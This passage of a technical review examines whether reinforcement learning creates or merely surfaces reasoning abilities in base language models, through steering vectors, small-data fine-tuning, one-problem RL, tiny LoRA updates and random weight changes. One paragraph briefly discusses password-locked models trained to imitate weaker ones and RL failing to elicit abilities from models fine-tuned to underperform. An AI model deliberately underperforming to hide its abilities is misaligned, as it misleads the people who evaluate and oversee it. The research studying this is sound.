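Accuracy peaked at α = 4 and changed little for values above 2. This suggests that the most likely answer is not always the best one, since larger values should otherwise have kept helping. Later work adjusts the method. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines exponents from 1 to 16 on the same model and test, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy to guide the sampling.

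### Steering a base model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. To make a behaviour more likely, they add a *steering vector*, which is a list of the same length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) finds such a vector by simple subtraction. It takes the average activation in passages where a model backtracks and subtracts the average over all the passages sampled.

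In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained their vectors instead. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a mix of a few recurring patterns, found the categories without human labels. They then fed the reasoning model's answers through its base model and marked the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector to move the base model's prediction towards the reasoning model's token at those places. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector.

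The two models run side by side on each new question. When they predict the same token, the program outputs it. When they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The base model then generates the token.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that this hybrid closes:

(hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy).

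On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, its RL-trained version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, so the hybrid closed 60% of the gap. Across four RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, but this seems to include one model trained with both distillation and RL. The average for the four models trained only with distillation is 8.5%.

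Small models and easy questions account for much of the 76%. On MATH-500, the hybrid closed 95% of a gap of only nine points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but 50% of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model. The contrast with distillation is most convincing at 32 billion parameters, where the RL and distilled models started from the same base model and both scored above 95% on MATH-500. At that size, the hybrid closed 60% of the gap for RL and 15% for distillation. This fits the view that RLVR uses what the base model can already do while distillation adds to it. However, Venhoff and colleagues concede that their way of training vectors may work less well for distilled models.

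The vectors matter. When the researchers replaced them with random ones of the same size, the hybrid did worse than the base model. When the researchers picked categories at random, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

However, this is a much weaker test of the base model alone than a fixed opening is. In the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, the program steered 12% of tokens on MATH-500, or about 120 interventions in a 1,000-token answer. A model that can usually solve the problem determines when each intervention happens and what kind it is. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use methods it already has. An opponent of the surfacing hypothesis could reply that a large part of solving a hard problem is taking each step at the right time, and that the base model lacked this ability.

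### What a match with an RL-trained model proves

When a base model with a fixed opening scores as well as its RL-trained version, RL was not necessary to reach that accuracy on that test. The base model could already carry out the solutions, so it passes the small-intervention test for latent capability. Equal scores alone don't show that RL did nothing else, because two models with the same average can solve different problems. For Olmo on MATH-500, exchanging the openings largely rules out that possibility.

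The opening also improved the base model's results under repeated sampling. With it, Qwen3-14B solved 62% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 38% without it. The RL-trained version solved 58% without the opening. A base model's failures under one prompt can therefore make it look as if RL taught the model something new.

Matching an RL-trained model is weaker evidence if the RL run was short or used a narrow set of problems. Wang and colleagues' own runs lasted 300 updates and trained on MATH alone, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B, fell short of its RL-trained version, scoring 85.2% on MATH-500 with its opening and 89.7% after RL.

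RL may add more on harder problems. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the base Olmo-3-7B model solved 57% with the opening, while the RL-trained version solved 69% without it. On AIME 2025, the figures were 44% and 57%. Each test has only 30 problems, so the RL-trained model's lead of about four problems could partly be chance, but it appears in both years. A different opening might close the gap, or RL might have made usable some solutions that no short opening can bring out.

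These experiments provide no evidence either way about problems that neither model solves. The base model may need a different prompt, or it may lack a step that the solution requires. Power sampling is unlikely to show which, since it favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability and gets no feedback when they are wrong. RL does get that feedback, and improvement on easier problems can help the model solve a harder one. Testing whether this happens requires training runs on problems where the base model fails even with the best available help.

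## Fine-tuning on very few examples

Another way to test for hidden ability is to train a model on so few examples that they probably can't teach it much. A thousand worked solutions cover only a tiny part of competition mathematics. If training on them lets a model solve many other problems, the model presumably had most of the ability already, and the examples mainly taught it what kind of answer to write.

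This inference has a gap, because one example can teach something new to a learner who has the prerequisites. Someone who can multiply and subtract may learn long division from a single worked example, despite being unable to do it before. So a large gain from little data shows that the model was close to having the ability, but not how close. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of training, RL reaches 99% of the best possible performance exponentially faster as initial skill rises. This gives theoretical support for part of the inference, but doesn't establish the converse, that fast learning always means the skill was already there.

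### From chat style to reasoning

The argument began with chat assistants. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the training that turns a model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any RL. The examples came mainly from online question-and-answer forums and human authors. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. This training was enough to produce a strong instruction-following model.

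Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues got base models to follow instructions without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts an explanation of the task and a few examples in the prompt. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this line of work and concludes that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

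### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two papers extended the idea to mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger models, including R1, solved too often. They collected solutions from official answers, human authors and reasoning models.

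Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, including the one they were about to train. They then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring long chains of thought. During testing they also used *budget forcing*, which meant adding "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning so that it continued.

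The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a Qwen model of the same size.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

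Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions it trained on correct, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning right answers. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the selected 1,000 brought no substantial gain. Both findings fit the idea that the examples brought out a way of reasoning the model already had. But choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or by length or diversity alone, made AIME results about 30% worse on average, so what the examples contained also mattered.

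Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's pretrained knowledge is and how well the examples show how to use it, rather than on how hard the task is. *Continually self-improving AI* concludes from s1 that reasoning capability is "latent in pretrained weights".

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because neither team started from a base model, and Alibaba's instruction training could have supplied some of the ability. Ye and colleagues' headline comparison is between LIMO's 57.1% on AIME and 6.5% for an earlier fine-tuned model, a difference of about 51 points. But Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for LIMO's own starting model, which LIMO beats by only about 30 points.

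A more serious problem is that the solutions came from Gemini, a stronger model. With budget forcing, s1 came within about three points of Gemini's own 60.0% on AIME. Long solutions from a stronger model show when to check a result, when to abandon an approach and how to divide a problem into cases. A thousand of them might be enough to teach such methods, and distillation can widen a model's coverage. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a better model, s1.1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. If the examples only had to trigger an existing ability, the choice of teacher should matter less. Training the student on its own correct solutions would test this more cleanly, since they contain no methods from outside.

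Evidence also suggests that a small dataset doesn't bring out everything. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning data, and concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best incomplete. The table shows a similar pattern. On MATH-500, the distilled model trained on 800,000 examples does no better than LIMO, but on AIME it leads by more than 15 points. The two models also had different teachers and starting models, so the comparison can't show how much the extra examples contributed.

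### Reinforcement learning on one problem

RLVR avoids the teacher problem because the model learns from its own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to one problem. They first ran RL on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during that run. They then restarted from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, filled every batch with 128 copies of one problem, and sampled eight answers to each copy.

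Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on all 1,209 problems. It raised the average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set. The ranking wasn't essential, since most of the problems tried individually raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

One problem that worked nearly as well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset gives 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. The model had little to learn from this problem. Before training, it already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

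The model mastered its training problem within 100 steps but continued to improve on other problems. With the sail problem, its average score across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the best problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Eventually the model's answers to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and its MATH-500 accuracy was 74%.

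GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is correct, so any further change in the model must come from another source. The training objective also included an entropy term that favours varied output. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this term led the model to write solutions in new ways, while the reward kept those solutions correct. Without the term, the model improved little after step 150.

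Most of the total gain has a simpler explanation. The table compares several ways of using the sail problem with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Method | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Sail problem as an example in the prompt | 59.0% |
| Entropy term alone, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4% |
| RL, rewarding any answer in the required format | 65.4% |
| RL, rewarding the dataset's answer | 72.8% |
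| RL on all 1,209 problems, rewarding the datasets' answers | 73.6% |

The format reward accounts for about 80% of the gain from RL on the sail problem. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained the box from which the grader reads the result. On the full set, the format reward alone reached 65.0%. Rewarding correctness as well added 8.6 points there and 7.4 points on the single problem. One problem could match 1,209 partly because this model learned so little beyond format from the larger set. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail problem in the prompt gave 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL on it, so most of that gain needed no training.

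The result also depends on the model. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH-500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and the training was unstable. The full set raised it even less, to 43.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem but reached 57.2% with all 1,209. Newer tests are more informative because Qwen models had probably seen the MATH-500 questions in pretraining. On AIME 2025, RL on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates such conflicting results to how well the model and the task are matched before RL begins.

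### Measuring adaptation in bits

The number of examples is a crude measure of what training adds, because one example can be a line or several pages long. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the information needed instead. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, written C(T_δ), as the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model with weights θ. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

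I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. There is no agreed cutoff for "short", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

No procedure can always find the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward a program's length. If its code takes 2,000 bits and its compressed examples take 8,000, its length is 10,000 bits.

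On the GSM8K word problems, pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo-3-32B to 72.2%. This version of the model predates mid-training, so the synthetic reasoning traces added at that stage can't explain the result. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and larger ones brought no substantial improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, accuracy didn't level off until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

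This partly reconciles the small-data results with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model can need very little information to do well and far more to do as well as possible. Pretraining is still essential. The best accuracy the researchers got from Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained ones. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because the models' best performance had become much easier to reach. That post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the change.

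Chen, Perin and colleagues had earlier found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for GSM8K, and concluded that reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores. The method's failure is therefore weak evidence that no short program exists.

The bit count ignores how much computation a program does, which matters especially for RL. A very short program could contain the sail problem, its answer and an instruction to run GRPO from a standard library, yet generate more than a million answers as it ran. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that each right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of useful information. A run of 1,400 steps with 1,024 answers each could supply up to 1.4 million bits, although the true figure would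 be far lower once nearly all the answers were correct. These bits don't add to the program's length, because the program computes the rewards itself.

In this way, a short program could build a procedure the base model lacked. The rules of chess and a self-play learning algorithm also take up little space, yet together they can produce strong play from a network that starts with no knowledge of the game. A low bit count is good evidence that training did not bring in a large body of solutions from outside, but it doesn't rule out that the model developed something new during training.

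### Testing with planted abilities

The experiments so far have no independent record of what the model could do before training. Researchers can create one by hiding an ability on purpose. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced *password-locked models*, which they fine-tuned to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Because the password brings out the ability, the experimenter knows the model has it.

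A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance without the password. Fine-tuning could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords, and RL often worked when there were no demonstrations. These results show that a few examples can bring out an ability that is present. To conclude that an ability was present because a few examples brought it out, we would also need to see the same examples fail on a comparable model that never had it. An artificial lock may also be easier to undo than a natural weakness left by pretraining. *Exploration Hacking* reports that RL can fail to draw out the abilities of models fine-tuned to underperform in particular ways.

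Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied rare behaviour in models that had not been locked. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games from a player whose strategy they knew exactly, then applied RL. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win at least once, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. If an action wins once in a thousand attempts, a run would need about 4,400 groups of eight to reach even odds. The 35-group threshold shifted with the learning rate, algorithm and model size, but the count still predicted the outcome. Whether RL brings out a rare ability can therefore depend on the length of the run as well as on the model.

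*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related calculation to predict which behaviours will spread from an SFT model during RL. If a share π of answers show a behaviour, its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), change at a rate of approximately

2κη × g × π × (1 − π),

where g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 1% of answers gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. If g is close to zero, its frequency hardly changes.

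Developers can make use of this dependence on the starting point. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen and colleagues (2025) added examples of exploratory and exploitative behaviour to the SFT data, and the models then gained significantly more from RL on two reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary RL can also amplify a rare behaviour planted earlier, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* warns that the amplified traits may be undesirable.

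## Training very few parameters

Researchers can also restrict what a model learns by limiting how many parameters training may change. If RL scores nearly as high when it adjusts a few hundred parameters as when it can adjust all of them, most of the ability must come from the parameters that stayed fixed, because a few hundred can't store much new knowledge.

### From LoRA to a single number

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

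W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the *rank* of the update. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 update to it has only 8,192 parameters. Models have hundreds of matrices, so even rank-1 updates total about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B.

LoRA-XS uses structure that W already has:

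W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks W into input directions (V), an output direction paired with each (U), and the strength of the connection between each pair (Σ). LoRA-XS uses the r strongest connections and trains only R, an r × r matrix. At rank 1, R is a single number, and setting it to 0.1 makes the strongest connection 10% stronger.

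Morris and colleagues reduce the count further with TinyLoRA, which builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only their multipliers:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Suppose u is 1 and P₁ has the rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3). With v₁ = 0.1, R has the rows (0.05, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.03). Training can scale all four entries of R together or flip their signs, but it can't change the ratios between them.

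Several matrices can also share multipliers. If a model has n layers with m adapted matrices each, and every n_tie matrices share a set of u multipliers, the number of trained parameters is n × m × u / n_tie. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and TinyLoRA adapts seven matrices in each, so there are 196 trained parameters when u is 1 and nothing is shared. Sharing each multiplier among about 15 matrices reduces the number to 13. If all 196 matrices share one multiplier, training adjusts a single number that changes all of them.

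### Scores after small updates

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen models with GRPO on 8,523 of the harder problems in an existing training set and tested them on six mathematics tests. The table gives the average score in percent and the share of the gain from full training that each update size achieved.

| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Share of gain |
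|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | – | 37.2 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | not reported | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91% | 52.9 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needed more parameters. It recovered 29% of the gain with 16 parameters and 80% with 252.

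The percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may use a baseline from a different model. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists them for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. If the small-update runs started from the instruction-tuned model, part of the apparent gain came from Alibaba's instruction training. If they started from the base model, only the label is wrong and the percentages are still valid.

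The paper's headline result is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. But their table lists this model at 88.2% before training, and 76.0% is the 3-billion-parameter model's score. The gain could therefore be 15 points or only about three. Elsewhere they report 94.7% with 13 parameters and name the model as Qwen3-8B.

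The comparison is safer for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the same name in both papers, but small updates do less well on it. On AIME 2024, it scored 30% with 100,352 trained parameters and 40% with full training. That difference is three problems in a single run, and Zeng and colleagues report an average of 24.0% for the fully trained model over 32 runs. The AIME gap may therefore be luck, but full training still leads by 3.4 points on the average of the other five tests. Some of the gain from small updates may also come from formatting, because this model started at 63.6% on MATH-500 but scored 72.2% without a chat template in the contamination audit.

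### Why imitation needs larger updates

SFT did much worse than RL when both trained the same number of parameters. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues got 91% with RL and 83% with SFT when training 13 parameters, and 95% and 84% when training 120. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

They explain the difference by the amount of information each method asks the model to absorb. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, each reward carries

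H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Four answers to a question that the model gets right 76% of the time supply about 3.2 bits in total, and at 95% they supply 1.1 bits. A written solution carries far more, because fitting it means predicting every token. If the model gives each of its 200 tokens a probability of one half, the solution contains 200 bits.

Most of those bits have nothing to do with getting the right answer. Suppose a solution to the problem about music students starts with "Let x be the number of students" and then divides 834 by two-thirds. SFT makes both the phrase and the division more probable, since nothing in the solution marks which one matters. In RL, if the phrase is equally common in correct and incorrect answers, the updates to its probability tend to cancel out over many samples, while the updates that make the division more probable accumulate. An update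 with few parameters can therefore capture what is rewarded without fitting the wording.

Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment doesn't isolate it. The SFT solutions came from the dataset, so they differed from the model's own answers in style as well as in information. If the true baseline was 88.2%, the small SFT runs made the model worse, and a harmful change of style could explain that. SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a fairer comparison. Those answers also contain irrelevant wording, but the model already assigns that wording a high probability.

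### What 208 bits can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, or 26 bytes, about enough for a 26-character phrase. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits, so the update could store at most 20 answers. It is too small to hold a collection of theorems or worked methods for many kinds of problem, so any such knowledge the trained model uses must come from the frozen weights.

Triggering a useful behavior can take much less information. A two-token opening nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500, and any two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can be written in 34 bits. Training thirteen parameters could likewise make a model write out its steps, check its results or put its answer in a box. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and that only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Their models did tend to write longer answers when more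 parameters were trained.

The limit doesn't settle whether RL can produce new combinations of old skills. In the earlier five-step example, a single number that made every step more reliable could produce the large gain, and 208 bits are more than enough to encode it. The limit does support the surfacing hypothesis for the component skills, since 13 parameters could hardly have taught them. But the hypothesis also requires that the base model could already combine those skills at a reasonable rate, which still has to be shown.

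The argument also applies only to the run that trained very few parameters. Full training might reach a similar average score by changing the model in other ways, some of which might require more trainable parameters.

### Rank-1 updates and the Tina models

The evidence that very small updates work is weaker outside the Qwen family. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and that it barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 60% on GSM8K, while the Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%.

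*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives stronger results for Llama with larger updates. The researchers used the base model Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's pretraining data makes it harder to tell what RL has added. With the best learning rate for each method, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training on GSM8K and MATH. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder problem set whose makers had removed overlap with common tests. LoRA adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as full training and did similarly well on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Both methods also produced longer chains of thought with backtracking and checking.

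One reason to expect this is that the rewards carry little information, at most one bit per answer. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Three million 16-bit parameters can hold 48 million bits, 150 times as much. By the same reasoning, Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, because R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million answers and so supplied at most 5.3 million bits. In SFT, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind on datasets that exceeded their capacity.

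Rank-1 LoRA is therefore good evidence that RL needs little capacity, but it doesn't imply that RL makes only a simple change to the model, since forty-eight million bits are six megabytes, enough for the text of several novels. Which matrices are trained also matters. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward blocks, even with about the same number of parameters.

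In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used RL to train LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They compared five adapters with models that other teams had trained with full RL on the same data. Four of the five scored higher than their fully trained counterparts on average across six tests. The best adapter averaged 50.6%, compared with 41.6% for its counterpart and 41.2% for the starting model, and cost about $9 to reproduce.

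The comparison favours the adapters. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, and some of the tests are very small. On AIME 2024, the model solved 14 of 30 problems (46.7%) at rank 32 and 6 (20.0%) at rank 64, but the averages over all six tests differed by only 1.5 points. The better-supported conclusion is that ranks from 4 to 64 work about equally well.

Wang and colleagues propose that LoRA quickly teaches a model the format of reasoning and leaves its knowledge mostly intact. In most runs, the best checkpoint came just before or around the point where format rewards and answer lengths became unstable. Training accuracy had no similar turning point. This timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The starting model had already learned from R1 to write long chains of thought, so the experiment can't show that the skill came from pretraining.

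### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did without training steps altogether. They made 5,000 altered copies of a model by adding random noise to all its weights:

θ′ = θ + σε,

where θ stands for the original weights, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve, and σ, between 0.001 and 0.003, sets its size. They scored every copy on 200 training problems and kept the best 50. Those 50 copies then voted on the answer to each test question. Gan and Isola call this method RandOpt.

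Gan and Isola found that useful changes are common near a large pretrained model's weights, and they call this region a "thicket" of task experts. In a test of 500 random changes, all of them made Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct less accurate on GSM8K, but 64% left the 32-billion-parameter model at least as accurate as before. Changes that improved performance on one task often worsened it on others.

The table gives some of their results in percent. In Countdown, a model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

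| Model and task | Before | GRPO, one answer | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B (base), MATH-500 | 31.3 | 52.0 | 59.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B (base), MBPP | 29.1 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.1 | 13.0 | 8.4 |

RandOpt adds random noise to every weight, but it adds very little information about the task. The noise can be regenerated from a seed, so specifying the best of 5,000 copies takes about 12 bits, and specifying the best 50 takes about 400 bits. The size of a change to the weights therefore doesn't reliably show how much information training added.

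In Gan and Isola's controls, RandOpt did almost nothing for networks without pretraining, and it failed on the small model GPT-2. In a toy experiment on curves, they found useful random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve, but not to an untrained one. RandOpt's improvement of the Olmo base model, whose training data is public, is evidence against the possibility that the random changes merely undid deliberate underperformance.

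Two other controls weaken the case for hidden experts. On GSM8K, 19.0 points of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's improvement came from correct answers that the strict checker had rejected for their format, and 12.3 points came from correcting wrong answers. Voting also accounts for much of the advantage over RL. On Countdown, the scores of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct trained with PPO and GRPO rose to about 79% when the final answer was also chosen by a vote over 50 answers.

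### The same gains from a frozen model

A follow-up study, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on changing the weights. The researchers first reproduced the gains with the original code, then changed less and less of the network. On Countdown, adding noise to just one component of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's first layer recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

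Finally, they left the network unchanged and altered only its *logits*, the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. They gave each copy a random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary, which stayed fixed across all questions. One copy might use "so" slightly more often and "therefore" less often. Selection and voting worked as before. The table compares this method with random weight changes and with simple voting, without selection, over 50 ordinary samples from the original model.

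| Test (Olmo-3-7B-Instruct) | One answer | Random weights | Random token bonuses | Simple voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

Random preferences between words contain no mathematics, yet they work about as well as random weights. With 5,000 copies for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Their approximation of how small weight changes shift the logits predicted about 90% of the changes in the model's most likely token.

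Simple voting with the unchanged model scored 92.1% on Countdown, which conflicts sharply with the 66.8% that Gan and Isola reported for the same model in the original paper. They had used the weakness of voting as evidence that the altered copies contained something more. In the newer result, the unchanged model's most frequent answer was usually correct, so it already had the ability by the sampling test. However, this is the instruction-tuned version of Olmo, and its developers' post-training could have contributed to that ability.

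Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 34.3% with voting at the best temperature and 37.4% with selected weight changes. The difference was larger on a chemistry task, where the selected copies scored 24.9% and simple voting at most 6.9%. Most of that difference was an artefact, because the copies chose the most common category for 76% of questions, and choosing it every time would have scored 31.9%.

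Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that real experts exist near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. But the benchmark gains alone are no longer good evidence for such experts.

### Tasks the model can hardly do

Small or random changes are most informative on tasks the starting model almost never solves, because ordinary sampling can't easily explain a success there. The closest case in Gan and Isola's table is their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which solved 0.1% of Countdown problems at first, 8.4% with RandOpt and 13.0% with GRPO, even though RandOpt had 50 votes. RandOpt beat GRPO on the same task for every larger model they tested. This fits the idea that step-by-step training has an advantage when useful behaviour is rare, but the evidence comes from one small model on one task.

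It would help to know how many of these problems the original models could solve in 50 attempts. The figures Gan and Isola describe as pass@50 look too low. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, they report 40.5%, compared with 41.0% for voting. A vote can be correct only if at least one sample is, so true pass@50 should normally be well above the voting score. We therefore can't use these figures to tell whether RandOpt went beyond the original models' coverage. Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes can take a model beyond its existing abilities, and they observe that the gains level off.

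Reproducing the effects of full RL on other models would be a harder test for small updates. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B already checked and revised its work before RL, and that this changed little with training. In Mistral-Small-24B, a base model from another developer, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the answers to about half after RL. Its pass@k on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 also stayed 13 to 30 points above the base model's as k rose to 128. If training only 13 parameters could reproduce those changes, RL could plausibly be activating abilities the base model already had, even where it appears to expand the set of problems the model can solve.

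Qu's chained digit operations would be a stricter test, because the model had mastered each operation but never combined them correctly. If training all the parameters, with help from easier problems or hints, taught the model the combinations and training only 13 parameters could not, RL would have done more than activate an existing ability.

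## How pretraining data shapes what reinforcement learning achieves

Experiments with small updates show how little RL has to change, but they don't show what the frozen weights already contained, because few developers publish their pretraining text. Several groups have therefore pretrained their own models or edited the text a model is trained on just before RL. They know what that text contains and can vary it, but they work mostly with very small models.

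### One format out of several

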